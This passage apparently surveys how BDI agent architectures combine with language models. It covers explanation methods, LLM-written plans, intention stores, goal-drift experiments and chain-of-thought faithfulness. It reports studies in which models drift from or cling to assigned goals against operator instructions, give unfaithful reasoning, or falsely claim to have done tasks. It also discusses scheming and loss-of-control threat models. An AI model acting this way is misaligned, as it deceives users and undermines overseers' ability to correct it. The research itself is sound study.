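In their example, an agent wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen, which requires a staff card, or better coffee from the office of a colleague named Ann, if she is in. It can also buy good coffee at a shop. Suppose that Ann is out and that the agent picks up its own staff card to go to the kitchen. If someone asks why it picked up the card, the program works through the tree of goals and plans above that action and collects three sorts of reasons:

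- **Desires:** the goals that the action served. The agent wanted kitchen coffee.
- **Beliefs:** the conditions that made the action possible or ruled out an alternative. The agent had its own card, a staff card was available, and Ann wasn't in her office.
- **Valuings:** preferences over options that were available but not chosen. The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

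A full explanation of a BDI agent's action can be long. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shortens it by having people ask why the agent did one thing *instead of* another. The program then gives only the reasons that bear on the difference. If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the program answers that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, full explanations grew with the number of relevant reasons, but the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once the full one had more than ten reasons.

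The method can only give reasons that are represented in the program. When a program tries its plans in a fixed order, as Jason programs do by default, the method reports that the earlier plans weren't applicable and doesn't mention any preference. This is accurate but leaves out the programmer's reasons for the order.

Winikoff and Sidorenko's *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* reports a survey in which participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings. The survey also provided evidence that explanations with only one reason were too short.

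The 2026 study tested how explanations affect trust. Winikoff recruited participants online and analysed 104 responses, after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers. The participants read about three situations involving a pancake-making robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none.

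People who read contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who read full ones, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale. But neither type of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who got no explanation. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce confidence.

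Participants didn't consistently prefer the contrastive explanations either. They preferred them in two situations, the full ones in two others, and had no clear preference in the rest. In one case, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. Participants may have wanted to know why it flipped the pancake at that moment, but the explanation left out that the pancake was ready.

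More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Winikoff considers that these two systems did, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations help people notice an agent's mistakes. A study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, which Winikoff cites, comes closer to testing this. Contrastive explanations didn't significantly improve people's understanding of the car, but they helped people judge who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

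An explanation also has to match what the program actually did. *AgentSpeaX* criticizes some earlier methods for relying on extra machinery that runs alongside the agent instead of using the agent's own execution. *Ex-Plan*, by Davies and Esfandiari, builds contrastive explanations from the triggers and conditions of an AgentSpeak agent's plans and from a record of its run. A language model can also explain its actions, but the reasons it gives may not be the real ones.

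Suppose the delivery robot takes the ramp, and someone asks why it didn't take the lift. The robot can answer that it believed the lift was blocked. If the lift was working, the engineer knows that the fault was in the belief, not the choice of plan. If the belief came from a simple sensor, the engineer can check the reading. If it came from a neural network, the explanation ends with the network's output, and finding out why that output was wrong requires other methods.

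## Combining the architecture with language models

If the lift and the ramp are both blocked, the delivery robot gives up, because its library has no other plan for reaching a room. A language model could supply one, such as asking someone in the mailroom to carry the parcel upstairs. The model could also take over more of the robot's work, including choosing what to do next.

Developers combine BDI ideas with language models in three main ways, which differ in what controls the agent's commitments:

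| Design | What adopts a commitment | What drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A BDI program that asks a language model for missing plans | The BDI loop, which may choose a plan that the model wrote | The BDI loop, when the plan finishes or fails |
| A language model with explicit stores of beliefs and commitments | The model proposes an entry, and ordinary code records it | Code closes the entry, after a fixed check or a judgment by the model |
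| A language-model agent that people describe in BDI terms | The model, each time it chooses an action | The model, by no longer acting on it |

A BDI loop can enforce a rule about stop orders, but if the language model controls the agent's commitments, an engineer can only instruct the model to obey such orders and measure how often it does.

### A BDI program that asks for missing plans

Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, in *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, extended AgentSpeak so that the loop calls a language model when no plan applies. The program sends the model the goal, the agent's beliefs, and the actions and goals the agent knows, with English descriptions written by the programmer. The model returns plans in a fixed format, and the program adds them to the plan library. These plans may contain new goals and beliefs, but only actions the agent already has. If the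 model fails to produce a plan, the intention fails, as it would have without the model.

In the paper's example, an agent on a grid has to reach home but can see only the neighboring squares. A good answer has three plans. If the agent is at home, it does nothing. If home is next to it, it moves there. Otherwise, it moves in a random free direction and tries again. Finding a free direction is a new goal without a plan, so the loop calls the model again when that goal comes up.

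The loop still adopts and drops every intention, but the language model writes the conditions that the loop checks. The random-walk plan applies whenever home is out of sight, so if walls surround home, the agent will wander indefinitely. A programmer can make the same mistake, but engineers can run a model checker on a programmer's plans before the agent starts running.

Ciatto and colleagues tested four models from early 2025 on this task, running each five times with no initial plans. GPT-4.1 succeeded in all five runs, as an agent with expert-written plans always does. Claude 3.7 succeeded in three, DeepSeek V3 in two and Gemini 2.5 Pro in one. Five runs are too few to rank the models, and all four are now old. The more lasting result is that plans can look reusable and still not work. Gemini's plans were all general, with variables in place of particular objects, yet it had the lowest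 success rate.

A language model can take several seconds to answer, so Ciatto and colleagues recommend suspending only the intention that needs the model's plan. The agent can then continue with its other intentions.

In one setup in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, the language model describes the situation and the available actions in a formal language, and a conventional planner works out the plan. If the planner can't read or solve the description, the model gets the error message and revises the description. This method could supply the action descriptions that AgentSpeak plans lack, although the resulting plan is only as good as the model's description.

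A more limited use of language models is translation. *Let Me Talk to You!*, by Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, presents ChatBDI, which lets people talk to existing Jason agents in ordinary language. The model turns each sentence into a formal message, and the BDI program determines how the agent responds. The model still affects which goals the agent receives, because a "tell" message gives it a belief while an "achieve" message gives it a goal. If the model translates "room 12 needs its parcel" as a "tell" message, the robot may record the request without acting on it.

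At the other extreme, a language model can rewrite the agent. *Self-Evolving Software Agents* (Robol and Giorgini, 2026) adds a module that runs beside the BDI loop and starts when the agent perceives something it can't interpret or use. The module can write new goals, actions and rules for selecting intentions. Given a text description of a simulated world and a few basic commands, the prototype found workable goals and wrote code to pursue them. Robol and Giorgini give no success rates, and they report that the agent had trouble retaining useful behavior and became less reliable in more complex surroundings. The loop still selects the intentions, but a language model may have written the selection rules, so keeping the loop separate from the model no longer guarantees much.

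### A language model with a store of commitments

In *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026) built a whole BDI loop around a language model because errors accumulate from step to step. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has only about a 4% chance of getting through 30 steps without a mistake. Their program keeps beliefs, the current intention and a plan library outside the model, and checks the result of each step before continuing.

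The model writes each intention together with a condition for success. Code drops the intention when the condition holds or when the agent has used up its allotted cycles. Lawton and colleagues prefer conditions that code can check without calling the model, such as whether the belief store contains a final answer. This check is reliable and takes little compute, but it also accepts wrong answers. One question was how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon at his record pace. The agent looked up the speed of light instead of his pace and answered 0.00036, when the correct answer is 17.

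The test used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 53 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, files and calculations. The agent answered five questions correctly (9.4%) whether it started with an empty plan library or with 52 plans from earlier runs. The stored plans improved its reasoning on the Moon question, where it found the right figures and calculated 16.95, but this was marked wrong because the scoring required an exact match. With three attempts at each question, the agent answered seven correctly (13.2%), six of them on the first attempt.

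Lawton and colleagues didn't run Qwen3-8B without the BDI loop, so they can't say whether the loop helped. The most common failure was a web search that returned wrong or irrelevant information, and keeping better track of commitments wouldn't fix that.

An explicit store should be more useful when an agent has to remember to do something later. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, test this with a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent continues an everyday activity and decides whether any of its delayed tasks is due. It may have to take medicine at nine in the evening, or book an appointment when a slot opens. Some cues appear only if the agent checks a hidden source such as an inbox, and some messages cancel, reschedule or change a task. The score penalizes both missed tasks and false alarms:

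F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of due tasks the agent carried out, FP the number of actions it took that weren't due, and FN the number of due tasks it missed.

Liu and Gabriel compared eight models in eight setups, and no setup was best on every measure. Letting the agent turn on periodic reminders to check hidden sources gave the highest overall score, 65.1%. A written to-do list scored 62.8%, with fewer false alarms. Automatic reminders every half hour worked best for tasks that had changed, but they caused so many false alarms that the overall score fell to 57.8%. Even with those reminders, agents carried out only 15.8% of the tasks that depended on hidden sources other than the clock.

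In *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, Zhao and Wu (2026) got better results on the same week with a stricter store. Each intention is a record with a trigger, an action and a status of pending, done or cancelled. The model reads new messages and judges whether they reschedule, change or cancel a pending intention. Code then updates the record and shows the model only intentions that are still pending and might be due. The model can still misjudge whether someone has cancelled a task, but once it judges the task cancelled, it can't later forget and carry it out.

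The results for the model DeepSeek-Chat were:

| Memory | F1 score | Changed tasks missed | False alarms per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the conversation | 67.7% | 55.6% | 6.3 |
| Six ordinary memory systems | 46.5% to 58.3% | 66.7% to 100% | 6.3 to 57.5 |
| Store of intentions | 82.9% | 22.2% | 8.8 |

Adding any of the six ordinary memory systems gave worse results than adding no memory. These systems retrieve notes by their similarity to the present situation, which doesn't reliably separate a cancelled appointment from one that still stands. A record of past text therefore doesn't work as an intention, which needs a status that changes.

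The percentages for changed tasks appear to come from only nine tasks, so they are rough. Zhao and Wu's system also checks hidden sources before it decides. It makes more calls to the model, taking 16.4 minutes for the week instead of 1.3. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the records and how much from the extra checking.

The store helped a much smaller model, Gemma-E2B, even more, raising its score from 4.2% to 66.2%. But Gemma still missed 77.8% of the changed tasks. Code can preserve a weak model's intentions, but it can't compensate when the model fails to recognize that an intention should change. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) also reports gains over existing memory methods from a store that links each objective to the evidence for it and separates noticing a cue from deciding to act on it.

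### Agents that only fit the description

In their survey, Agiollo and Omicini deliberately include agents whose developers never mention beliefs or intentions. If such an agent keeps a text description of its surroundings, the survey maps the text onto a BDI agent's beliefs. This mapping helps compare systems but doesn't add anything to them.

Suppose the delivery robot runs on a language model and writes "take the parcel to room 12" in its notes. At each step, the model reads the note with the rest of its input and chooses an action. No filter tests new options against the note, and no rule determines when to delete it. The robot may still deliver the parcel every time. But even if an engineer calls the note an intention, they have to test the robot to find out what it will do when the recipient cancels.

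### The argument that readable agents are safer

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that language agents are much safer than agents that learn their goals through reinforcement. They define a language agent as a program that stores its beliefs, desires and plans as ordinary sentences and calls a language model to act on them. Their main examples are the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town, who record what they observe, write a plan for each day, and revise it as events occur.

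Part of the argument is that developers can tell such an agent what they want in plain language. Researchers once tried to teach a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, but the robot learned to flip the brick over instead. A language agent would receive the instruction "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and its language model can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it.

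Language agents can also tell means from ends. In another experiment, agents learned to open chests with keys where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, they kept collecting keys they didn't need. A language agent whose written goal is to open chests can work out that extra keys are useless.

Finally, people can read the agent's goals and plans, and stop the agent if they find a dangerous one. A less capable model could do much of this checking.

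Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate the effect with an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith of the chance that people permanently lose control to artificial general intelligence, if someone builds it. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones (0.4), that some systems then seek power (0.65), that they succeed in disempowering humanity (0.4), and that this is a catastrophe (0.95). The result is about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest dividing the first and third figures by ten and halving the second:

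0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005

That is 0.05%. More modest reductions of 50%, 25% and 50% give 1.9%. They offer both calculations as illustrations, and the reductions are their own judgments. They judge power-seeking systems less likely to succeed mainly because people could detect dangerous plans by reading them.

Kirk-Giannini later stressed in a reply to a critic, Yum, that the argument concerns loss of control, not misuse. If a thief tells a language agent in plain English to bring the laptops to the loading dock, the agent's plan will be readable, but someone has to read it in time to stop the theft.

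One objection is that the language model might have its own goals and write plans that secretly serve them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the model has no information showing that its answers control an agent, or how the agent works. It also doesn't learn while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term scheme only by writing it into the agent's memory, where people could read it.

The first part of this reply no longer describes how developers build agents. Lawton and colleagues tell the model how the program will use each of its outputs, because this makes the outputs easier to process. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to act as agents, as in the Crafter experiment on when to plan. A badly chosen reward can therefore shape the model before anyone gives it a goal in English. The point about memory is stronger, but it assumes a reader would recognize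 a scheme from the text.

### Whether written reasoning shows what drives the model

Written reasoning is *faithful* if it describes what actually led to the model's choice. It is *monitorable* if someone can detect misbehavior by reading it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats these as separate questions. Suppose a robot that is stealing laptops writes "take the laptops to the dock, because the lift is free". The lift may not be why it chose the dock, but a guard who read this could still stop the theft.

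The most direct evidence about agents comes from Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately, to find out which move it would choose based on its reasoning so far.

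The model's preference typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning, so much of the text that reads like deliberation came after the model had reached its final preference. In the 753 of 1,276 decisions where the researchers could identify an explicit statement of the choice, the preference had almost always settled before that statement, typically 523 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier.

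The later text may still have influenced the move, because the halfway point is visible only in hindsight. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it in every case where it had been less than 70% confident of its eventual move. Even when it was at least 95% confident, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed its preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. Directly pushing the model's internal state toward a particular move had much less effect, producing that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push.

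The experiment gives stronger evidence that people can correct language agents through text than that they can understand them by reading it. Text clearly affects what the model does, but it isn't a complete record of why. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still walked into it. If a BDI robot did this, an engineer could look for the fault in its plans. With a language model, the correct report rules out the explanation that the model missed the wall, but it doesn't show why the model kept walking.

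An agent that is easy to correct is also easy to misuse, since anyone who can insert a sentence can redirect it. A commenter on the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper asked why it didn't discuss attacks on the underlying model. Such attacks had worried the researcher Paul Christiano when he worked on a similar design.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered an experiment in which a hint in the prompt changed a model's answer, but the model's reasoning never mentioned the hint. They replied that language agents wouldn't get biased prompts, and that GPT-4 didn't show the effect when they tried it. But an agent that reads emails and websites receives text from people who want to influence it. According to the title of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the way such cues reach the model affects how faithful its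 reasoning is, so one test with GPT-4 can't show that language agents' reasoning is faithful in general.

Okcu and colleagues studied one fairly small model in a simple world, and larger models may behave differently. Future models may also do less of their reasoning in words. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites research on models that reason in numerical states instead of text. It also cites a September 2026 *Fortune* report that safety experts feared the architecture of OpenAI's Astra would make models harder to control.

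A language agent's program feeds the stored plan back to the model at later steps, so the plan is one cause of what the agent does next. This is one advantage the plan has over the agent's reasoning, but people can rely on reading the plan only if the agent follows it.

### Keeping goals and dropping them

Rauno Arike and colleagues measured how well agents stick to their goals in *Technical Report* (2025). They define goal drift as a tendency to move away from an assigned goal when other goals compete with it, or after pursuing another goal as a means to an end. All the agents they tested drifted to some degree. They linked this partly to pattern-matching, which grew stronger as the record of earlier steps got longer.

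Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, mostly from 2025. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to protect the environment instead. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models essentially did not. Lawton and colleagues justify their BDI loop partly by claiming that language models routinely abandon commitments. This result is evidence against that claim as a generalization about language models.

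The newer models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, even though they were still instructed to maximize profit. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a second simulation, where agents decided the order of patients in an emergency room, most models recovered, so the effect depends on the task.

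Menon and colleagues also tested whether agents drop a goal when they should. After a model had spent 15 steps maximizing profit, the researchers instructed it to minimize emissions instead. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although Sonnet usually switched when it reasoned in text before acting.

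Qwen thus stopped pursuing its assigned goal in one experiment and kept pursuing an outdated one in another. In both cases, it continued the pattern in the record of earlier steps. A BDI program wouldn't make this mistake, because it stores its goals separately from its history. If an operator replaced the goal, the program would pursue the new one, however long it had pursued the old one.

Another experiment posed a problem similar to cleaning up after an abandoned intention. Agents had to reduce emissions until they reached a threshold and then return to maximizing profit. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini some time after the switch, most correctly identified profit as the current goal and put new money into profitable stocks. But they often kept the environmental stocks they had inherited, even though their instructions required them to use the whole budget for the current goal.

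In a simpler test, Menon and colleagues gave models one goal in the operator's instructions and the opposite goal in a user's message. Qwen usually followed the operator, yet it drifted easily in the longer simulations. Gemini usually followed the user but was good at switching goals. Developers therefore can't judge an agent's persistence from how it handles a single conflict between instructions.

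### Whether language-model agents have intentions

Gatti and colleagues state that language models lack goals and intentions, and they use a BDI program to supply them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are sympathetic to the idea that language agents really have beliefs and desires, but say their safety argument doesn't depend on it. An engineer can ask whether anything in the system functions as an intention without settling whether the system has genuine mental states. On Bratman's account, an intention rules out conflicting options, prompts the agent to look for ways to carry it out, and persists until there is good reason to reconsider it.

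The newer models' steady pursuit of profit fits part of this description, but their instructions remained in the text they read at every step. An agent that made a fresh choice each time from the same instructions would also look persistent. The experiments therefore show that the models reliably follow a standing goal, but not that they carry a decision forward. The inherited drift suggests that much of the persistence comes from the surrounding text, since some models pursued a different goal when given a different history.

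Okcu and colleagues use "commitment" for the point where the model's preferred move stops changing. This is closer to making up one's mind than to having an intention about the future. Their agent received no record of its earlier moves, so its choice at one step could affect its reasoning at the next only by changing its position or what it was carrying. They caution that such terms describe measurements and aren't evidence of intentionality.

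A model's statements about the future are no better as evidence of intention. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen et al., 2026) studies chatbots that say "I will remind you tomorrow" when they won't run again until the user writes. The model may produce the same sentence as a person who intends to send a reminder, but nothing in the system will act on it.

Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and other later actions. Four small open models made a false promise or claimed to have done something they hadn't in 45.9% of their replies when they had no tools and no information about when they would run. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4% of its replies, although it also judged the replies. It mostly avoided the problem by declining or asking questions. When a suitable tool was available, every model still sometimes promised an action without using the tool to arrange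 it.

When the small models had no way to do what the user asked, telling them that they couldn't act between messages cut their failures nearly in half. It made no difference when they had a scheduler, because they failed by not using it. A program that checked the model's promises worked better than detailed instructions and led to fewer unnecessary refusals. It compared each promise with the available tools and the calls the model had made, and had the model rewrite any reply that failed. With a scheduler, a promise to send a reminder tomorrow passes this check only if the model has called the scheduler, which keeps the task after the conversation ends.
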